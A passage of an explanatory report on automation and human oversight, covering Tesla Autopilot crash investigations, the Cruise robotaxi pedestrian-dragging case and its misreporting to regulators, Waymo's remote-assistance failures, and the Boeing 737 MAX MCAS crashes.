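Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, from 2018 to August 2022, they examined video, crash recorders and data logs. For the other 510 they relied mainly on the accounts that Tesla must file with the regulator, and added video and logs for some. Where those were missing, they assigned a level of confidence to their assessment. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts the crashes as follows:

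| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside | 489 | 16 |

The last row includes crashes with too little data, crashes that another driver caused and crashes in which Autopilot was off. It also includes 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system.

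The first row is the most informative about attention. In 109 of those crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 cases, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in eight. The people who made these estimates knew where the hazard was and were looking for it, so they probably overestimated a little how long a driver would have seen it, but that is unlikely to account for the cases with ten seconds or more. In a separate count of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all.

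The third row covers crashes involving confusion about who was steering. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer switched off while cruise control stayed on, and the car carried on at speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The drivers in these crashes had generally satisfied Tesla's monitoring, so the agency blamed the monitoring as well as the drivers.

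NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would do so much. When a driver tried to adjust the car's position, Autosteer resisted, then switched off if the driver persisted. Rival systems let the driver steer and then resumed, which made it easier to stay involved. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" and "team".

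### The recall, the courts and Full Self-Driving

On 12 December 2023, after several discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled just over two million cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was new software with more effective warnings and clearer signs of which functions were on.

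In April 2024, on the day it closed the main investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy worked. According to Quartz, it did so because cars with the new software had been in crashes and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Crashes alone would not prove that the remedy had failed, since no warning can prevent all of them. It is harder to determine whether drivers now look at the road more, because that requires data on their attention, which crash counts don't provide.

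Courts have had to divide the blame more exactly than regulators do. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that Tesla was 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with Autopilot on when his Model S ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which said it would appeal, had argued that the driver was solely at fault because he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The jurors put most of the blame on him, but they evidently also thought that a company could share responsibility for inattention it had made likely.

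Full Self-Driving extends the same arrangement to city streets and still requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA opened an investigation of it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A second investigation, in October 2025, covered about 2.9 million cars and concerned reports that the system had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes.

Tesla has also faced complaints about the opposite error. NHTSA investigated reports of "phantom braking", in which Model 3 and Model Y cars on Autopilot slowed suddenly for no visible reason. It has since closed that inquiry, but The BRAKE Report points out that closing a preliminary investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

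### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla defends Autopilot largely with statistics. It publishes the number of miles its cars travel per crash, which is much higher with Autopilot on than off, and exceeds the average for American drivers by even more.

One objection to Tesla's crash figures is that they leave out many crashes. Tesla typically reports miles driven per crash, counting only crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive-triggered safety device. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes reported to police. The car also has to transmit the data, which it can't do without a mobile signal or if the crash breaks its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of from its cars' data. Comparing Tesla's figures with those for all police-reported crashes would make its cars look several times safer than they are.

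Undercounting matters less when Tesla compares its own cars with and without Autopilot, because the company misses crashes in both groups. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets whether or not Autopilot is on, so the comparison favors Autopilot. A fair test would compare similar cars on similar roads.

NHTSA's review doesn't establish whether Autopilot reduces crashes overall either, because it counted crashes but not the miles driven without one. Autopilot might reduce crashes overall, for instance by keeping tired drivers in their lane, and still cause some that an attentive driver would have avoided. To find a defect, the agency only needed to establish that Autopilot caused such avoidable crashes.

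### What drivers learn from the car

Tesla warned drivers about the limits of Autopilot more than 50 times in the Model X manual. Before using Autosteer, owners had to acknowledge a notice that it did not make the car autonomous, and the car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turned Autosteer on. The Mountain View driver's wife remembered someone telling him the same thing.

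Using the car gave drivers a different impression. Autopilot worked on roads that the manual ruled out, which Tesla defended to the NTSB by saying that the driver decides where to use it. In March 2019, another driver died under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, on a highway with more than 34 side roads and driveways in the surrounding five miles. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time and stop the chime with a touch. Above all, the car usually drove well. It is uncertain how much the name "Autopilot" added to this impression, because NHTSA judged what the name implies but did not measure its effect separately.

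The Mountain View crash is the strongest evidence that better information alone would not keep drivers attentive. The driver had owned the car for about four months, watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and knew exactly where it went wrong. He had also caught the error before, which may have convinced him that he would catch it again. If a manufacturer wants drivers to believe its warnings, it has to build the car to match them, so that automated steering does not work on roads it was not designed for and an alert sounds within seconds when the driver looks away.

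## Cruise and Waymo cars without a driver

Tesla's drivers could have looked up at the road, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat. The people who can help it sit in an office, sometimes hundreds of miles away, and see the road through the car's cameras. They don't watch every car continuously. The software usually determines when to contact them, so this supervision works only if the software can detect when it can't handle a situation.

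Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In 2023 a Cruise car drove on when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo had the opposite problem in 2025, when its cars stood still all over the city.

### The Cruise accident

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb, with a human-driven Nissan beside it. The light turned green and both cars set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then began to cross there against the pedestrian signal.

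Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its conduct, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in their reports. The sequence below comes from Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | Event |
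|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane |
| −7.7 | Rising | The software predicts that she will cross the lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | Rising | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first |
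| −2.0 | 17.6 mph | The software loses track of her, and afterwards identifies her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Falling | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 mph | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Rising | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
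| 5.8 | Falling | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and slows the car |
| 8.8 | 0 mph | The car stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But Koopman thinks the acceleration may have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians in a crosswalk, and it left less time to react to anything unexpected.

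At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check whether two other road users might hit each other. Koopman's timeline doesn't support Cummings's claim that the car predicted the collision at least seven seconds ahead. By then, the software had predicted only that the woman would cross the car's lane. It did not predict that the car would hit her until 0.41 seconds before impact.

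Exponent concluded that the Cruise car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. No human driver could have reacted that fast. A computer should do better than a person in such an emergency, but the software took half a second to send the braking command, and the car braked hard only after the impact. A human driver would have had a chance to react earlier, in the nearly four seconds between the woman stopping in the next lane and landing in front of the car. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in that situation.

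### How the fallback state caused harm

Engineers call the fallback state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. The SAE defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and despite the name it needn't be the safest state available. After some collisions, Cruise's software was meant to stop the car on the spot, and after others to pull it out of traffic first.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes the car's wrong choice to three errors. The software misjudged where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. It registered a side impact, a mistake explained in part by the car's own body, which had blocked much of the lidar's view of her just before the collision. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second and then started moving again.

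A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body was holding the car back, which made one wheel spin. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car and slowed the car to a stop. If it hadn't, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cummings attributes the failure to computer vision having no memory, which is too sweeping. Cruise's software had tracked this woman for more than half a minute, and Uber had shown after Tempe that engineers can make software keep an object's history. The problem was that Cruise's software did not infer that a person who disappears a few feet from the car must still be close by.

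Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, so they could not have prevented any of this. One of them recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman recommends that a car should wait briefly for remote help after any collision. If this one had waited even ten seconds, the same staff might well have kept it still. He suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because the city had criticised it for cars stranded in traffic. If so, the company had fixed a frequent nuisance by automating a decision that a person needed to make after a collision.

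### What Cruise told regulators

A bystander called the emergency services, which neither Cruise nor its contractors did. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, knew the car had hit someone, yet Cruise's incident team in San Francisco classed the crash as minor 20 minutes after it happened. The team raised it to the most serious category after two hours. At 3.45 the next morning, someone stated clearly in the company's group chat that the car had driven on with the woman underneath it.

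More than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators that day. Cruise played or tried to play a video showing it. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that transmission problems kept regulators from seeing the crucial part, and that nobody from Cruise described it aloud. City officials saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with the company. Cruise's written report to NHTSA that day omitted the dragging, as did another report eight days later, and the video Cruise showed journalists stopped at the moment of impact.

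California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The woman spent almost a year in hospital. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise paid her more than $8 million.

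Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

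### Cummings's crash categories

A third of the Californian crashes that Cummings counted followed unexpected actions by other people, and she puts the Cruise accident in this group. Her examples of missed detections include Waymo cars that ran into poles, gates and flooded roads, because lidar has trouble with long, thin objects and can't measure the depth of water. The planning mistakes include paths around cyclists that didn't account for how a bicycle moves. She writes that designers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, and that the industry discovered on public roads how often false detections and other people's unexpected actions cause crashes.

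Giving each crash a single label can hide much of what went wrong. In the Cruise case, the label records how the accident began, with the Nissan, but leaves out the Cruise car's failure to detect the pedestrian beneath it, which made the injuries much worse.

Her figure of 50 per cent for possible false detections is shakier, because it rests on self-driving cars being hit from behind in a larger share of their crashes than human drivers are. That share can rise because the cars are hit from behind more often or because they have fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance and are hit from behind in 30 of them. A driverless fleet covering the same distance might also be hit from behind 30 times, but drive carefully enough to have only 30 other crashes. It would then be hit from behind in half of its crashes, even if it made no false detections.

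Reporting rules probably also raise the figure, because companies have to report their cars' crashes, while human drivers often don't report minor ones.

To test this inference properly, researchers would need the number of these crashes per mile. They would also need the cars' logs, so they could compare what the software detected with what the cameras showed. Drivers' complaints about phantom braking in Teslas make it plausible that false detections cause some of the crashes. The 50 per cent is best read as an upper limit on the share of crashes in which a car was hit from behind because it braked needlessly.

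### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a video link, so any delay in the connection is dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers almost 7 metres in half a second. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. A delay then mostly makes the car wait longer, provided it has stopped somewhere safe.

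According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Waymo and Zoox use remote assistance, while staff at the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide can drive their cars remotely. Waymo makes one exception by letting a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents move a stopped car remotely, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Waymo (2026) reported that in February its 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week, with about 70 remote staff on duty at any time. That is roughly one person for every 43 cars, or 340 miles of driving for each hour a staff member works. About half of the staff are in the Philippines. No common standard governs their work, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that companies seem to decide for themselves how much network delay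 is safe.

Prompt advice from remote staff can still be dangerous if it is wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), it then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

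Here the software was properly cautious and the person overrode it. Seven companies had assured Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office said this incident casts doubt on that claim. The car had little basis for rejecting the person's answer, because the software had asked about the very thing it was unsure of. A machine can check a person's advice only when it has independent evidence, and a Patriot operator who has to judge a computer's track faces the same difficulty.

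The wider problem began in the software. Austin's school district documented 19 times that Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, once while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update, which it said it had already installed by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update. The agency has not yet established the causes. The January case suggests that remote staff may have caused some of the violations, and updating the car's software would not necessarily prevent their mistakes.

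### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes the software sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small.

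This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and cars waited at dark junctions for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove off by itself, and Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but seems to have confused stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that the stoppages delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one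 of them at the substation.

The cars had handled more than 7,000 dark signals, so their driving was mostly adequate, but there were too few people to answer their requests for help. A simplified example shows how quickly staff can fall behind. If 10 remote staff support 400 cars, which is close to Waymo's ratio, and each request takes one minute, the team can answer 10 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request every 50 minutes, so the team receives 8 a minute and keeps up.

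In a power cut, each moving car might send a request every 10 minutes. The fleet of 400 would then send 40 requests a minute, and the queue would grow. It would level off only once 300 cars were waiting, because the 100 still moving would send just 10 requests a minute.

| Situation | Staff | Each moving car asks | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | Every 50 minutes | About 10 | Just over 1 minute |
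| Power cut | 10 | Every 10 minutes | 300 | 30 minutes |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 20 | Every 10 minutes | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Power cut, half the requests | 10 | Every 20 minutes | 200 | 20 minutes |

The first row assumes that requests arrive at random, and the others show where the queue settles. On an ordinary day, cars run into difficulty mostly independently of each other, so requests are spread out and a small staff is enough. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once, and because they run the same software, they respond in the same way. Some of several hundred human taxi drivers would have hesitated at the dark junctions, but they wouldn't all have needed permission from the same few people to go.

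The real situation can be worse than the example because stuck cars block others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. He suggested that ranking and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also questioned whether a car that waits in a traffic lane until someone helps it should be called Level 4, the SAE class for cars that must reach a safe state by themselves. Such a car is arguably Level 3, with its human backup in an office instead of in the car.

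Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the day itself, since Waymo did not suspend the service until nearly an hour after requests surged. But Waymo had designed the cars to wait for confirmation, and it kept that design as the fleet grew. It has since added an alert for sudden surges and a way to notify cars of a blackout, so that they request confirmation less often. In the example, the queue would disappear only if each car made less than one request every 40 minutes. Blackout information does not help, however, when a flood or an earthquake disrupts the cars in some other way, or when the mobile network on which all remote help depends fails.

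### Waymo's safety record

Waymo claims more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and "a record of improving road safety". Its researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons in which its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These comparisons are a better guide than a list of incidents, which leaves out the miles on which nothing happened. But they come from the company, and they depend on matching its cars with human drivers on similar streets and on estimating how many crashes human drivers never report.

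Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison over this distance. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that drove 100 million miles without killing anyone could still have a true rate as high as three deaths per 100 million miles, because a fleet with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

A crash in 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge even a single case. On 23 January, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary federal findings that the child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the one ahead, and that the Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but could not avoid her. Her injuries were minor.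 A careful human driver might have hit her too, or might have been driving more slowly past a school with children about. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for the setting.

After the impact, the car stopped in its lane and stayed there. According to the NTSB, a remote staff member called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This is roughly the procedure Koopman had recommended after the Cruise accident, and it worked because only one car needed help and a staff member was available.

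Crash rates don't reflect what happened during the power cut. If a stationary taxi makes an ambulance 40 minutes late, the delay doesn't count as a crash, so a fleet with an excellent crash record per mile could still block a city's emergency services on the day they are busiest.

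## Boeing 737 MAX and a single faulty sensor

Remote staff who help driverless taxis each look after dozens of cars. Each Boeing 737 MAX had two trained pilots at its controls, but two crews still lost control of their planes within five months. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

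### How MCAS worked

The MAX is an updated 737 with larger engines. Early in the design, Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) describes MCAS as a response to an imminent stall. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes its purpose more broadly, as improving handling and reducing the aircraft's tendency to pitch up.

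MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the stabiliser is called trimming, and it determines whether the aircraft holds its attitude without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. Pilots usually trim with an electric switch on the control wheel. The 737's trim scale runs from 0 units, which is fully nose-down, to about 17, and each unit is one degree. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on Lion Air 610, explains how the original version of MCAS operated:

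1. It could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for take-off and landing.
2. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran MCAS, and the two took turns from flight to flight. Each read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, a vane on the fuselage that turns with the airflow.
3. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
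4. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. If a pilot used the trim switch, MCAS stopped and reset. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

MCAS had a limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but no limit on the total movement over repeated activations. Boeing had assumed that pilots would always trim fully back to neutral before MCAS acted again. If the stabiliser starts at 6 units, and each time MCAS takes off 2.5 and the pilot restores only 1, the stabiliser is at 1.5 units after three rounds, and the fourth activation moves it fully nose-down.

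Two details made MCAS harder to counter. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that safeguard whenever MCAS was active. MCAS also moved the stabiliser at the faster of two speeds, but the pilot's switch used the slower one when the flaps were up. The pilot therefore had to hold the switch for longer than MCAS had run to undo the movement.

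### Growth during development

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds, where a small movement of the stabiliser has a large effect, and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall. Slower air exerts less force on the tail, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original.

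Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training covered MCAS. In its safety assessment, Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they already had a checklist, so it saw no need for a separate procedure. But in a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS's extension to low-speed flight. As a result, the manuals and training materials left out MCAS. A jury later acquitted the one technical pilot who stood trial.

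### The Lion Air crew that recovered

Mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft on 28 October 2018, after speed and altitude faults on earlier flights. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. MCAS activated once the flaps were up, and the crew trimmed against it several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

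After landing, the crew reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. KNKT concluded that this omission made it harder for the mechanics and the next crew to respond correctly, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

The cockpit should also have displayed the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10 degrees or more. Boeing had intended the message to be standard, but the display software enabled it only for airlines that bought an optional gauge, about 20 per cent of them. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety and scheduled a fix for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the gauge. According to KNKT, only the maintenance procedure for the missing message would have corrected the fault.

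### Lion Air 610

The next morning, the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Within ten seconds, the first officer told the captain that the airspeed displays disagreed, and the altitude displays soon did too. The false angle-of-attack reading caused all these warnings, because the aircraft's computers also used it to calculate speed and altitude.

When the flaps came up about two minutes after take-off, automatic trim ran for ten seconds and moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed partway back and ordered the flaps out again, which prevented MCAS from acting. About two minutes later the crew retracted them again. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this, so the pilots had probably not connected the flaps with the trimming.

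KNKT's timeline shows 21 activations over the next five and a half minutes, roughly one every 15 seconds. The captain countered each one. The first officer took over a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed. It matched the messages on the displays but dealt with speed, pitch and thrust, not the stabiliser. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the aircraft had a flight control problem, gave the crew seven new headings in about five minutes.

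Just over a minute before the end, the captain asked the first officer to fly. KNKT's timeline includes no mention of the trimming as he did so. The exchanges between MCAS and the first officer then went as follows:

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trimmed nose-down | First officer trimmed nose-up | Lowest recorded stabiliser position | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
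| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. Soon afterwards the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS was activating again when the recording stopped.

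KNKT also criticised the crew's flying, communication and use of checklists, weaknesses that instructors had already noted in training. But for more than five minutes the captain did much of what Boeing had expected, using the trim switch to relieve the force on the controls each time. He never learned what was causing it, and the method stopped working as soon as the first officer took over and used the switch less.

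### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling MAX pilots to disconnect the trim motor with the cutout switches, and leave it disconnected, if a false angle-of-attack reading set off repeated nose-down trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew disconnected the motor but later reconnected it.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's, and the captain's stick shaker started. The French accident investigation agency, BEA, which took part in the inquiry, wrote in its comments on the Ethiopian report that the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, although the stall-warning procedure called for disconnecting it. The third attempt succeeded, but the autopilot was also using false data. It lowered the nose to reach a supposed minimum speed that was above the aircraft's maximum,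 and disconnected after 33 seconds. The engines stayed at take-off thrust for the rest of the flight.

When the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain pulled on the column with 100 to 125 pounds (45 to 57 kg) of force, but trimmed for only two seconds. He countered the second activation fully, and the crew then used the cutout switches. That stopped MCAS, but it left the stabiliser at 2.3 units because nobody had undone the first activation. The captain was still pulling with 80 pounds of force.

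With the motor disconnected, the pilots could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The aircraft was now above its maximum speed, and the BEA judged that the air pressing on the tail made the forces on both the wheel and the column unmanageable. The data include two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS activated for the last time.

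### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, which a false sensor reading had triggered. The report left out the NTSB's comments, and the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself, for reasons given in NTSB (2022).

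The NTSB accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. The BEA wanted the report to list the crew's mistakes as contributing factors, and thought they mattered particularly in the first phase of the flight, before MCAS activated. It also criticised the airline for sending out new MCAS guidance through an electronic document system, with no way to check that pilots had understood it. The first officer had only 300 hours of flying experience, and the BEA thought events had overwhelmed him from the first warning.

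All the main parties had some stake in the outcome. The Ethiopian bureau is part of the transport ministry of a state that owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft. The detail the BEA gave makes it hard to leave the crew's actions out of the explanation. The BEA also remarked that pilots in simulator sessions found it instinctive to trim as much as necessary, but this is weaker evidence because those pilots presumably knew what they were there to examine. Even if a well-coordinated crew could have saved the aircraft, Boeing still had to show that it was reasonable to expect this of any MAX crew.

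### Boeing's assumption and what the crews faced

In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major hazard should be rare and may reduce the crew's control or add to their workload. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for design, procedures and training. Boeing justified the "major" rating by assuming that pilots would respond correctly and without delay.

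To test the rating, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the cockpit trim wheel turning, feel the column grow heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate a sensor failure, so the stick shaker and the speed and altitude warnings did not go off. After extending MCAS to low speeds, Boeing had pilots assess the hazard again, and the rating stayed the same.

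The NTSB compared these assumptions with the three flights and found that no crew had responded as Boeing expected:

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise unwanted trim | Other warnings had begun at take-off, before MCAS acted, and no crew ran the runaway stabiliser checklist at the first activation |
| They immediately trim away the extra force | The Lion Air 610 captain did so repeatedly, but MCAS kept restarting; the Ethiopian captain trimmed for two seconds after the first activation |
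| They do not need exceptional strength | The pull reached 93 pounds on Lion Air 610 and 125 on Ethiopian 302 |
| They treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser | MCAS trimmed in bursts, with pauses whenever the pilots trimmed back |

The turning trim wheel was also a limited clue. Another automatic function of the 737 often moves the stabiliser during take-off and climb, so pilots are used to seeing the wheel turn on its own.

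The crew that recovered identified the problem only after several activations. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but they show that Boeing could not rely on an immediate response.

FAA guidance allowed manufacturers such as Boeing to assume that pilots would act at once to relieve a heavy control. The Jakarta Post quotes KNKT's finding that Boeing's assumptions matched industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". Because Boeing expected pilots to catch a false activation, it could accept a system that relied on one sensor and had no procedure of its own. Those choices made a false activation more likely and harder for pilots to recognise.

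Kahn and colleagues regard MCAS as a departure from Boeing's own design principles. Boeing traditionally gives the pilot final authority and designs controls around what pilots already know, while Airbus sets limits that the pilot cannot override. Either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently. But 737 pilots had learned to expect that pulling back on the column would stop nose-down trim, and on the MAX it didn't.

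### The redesign

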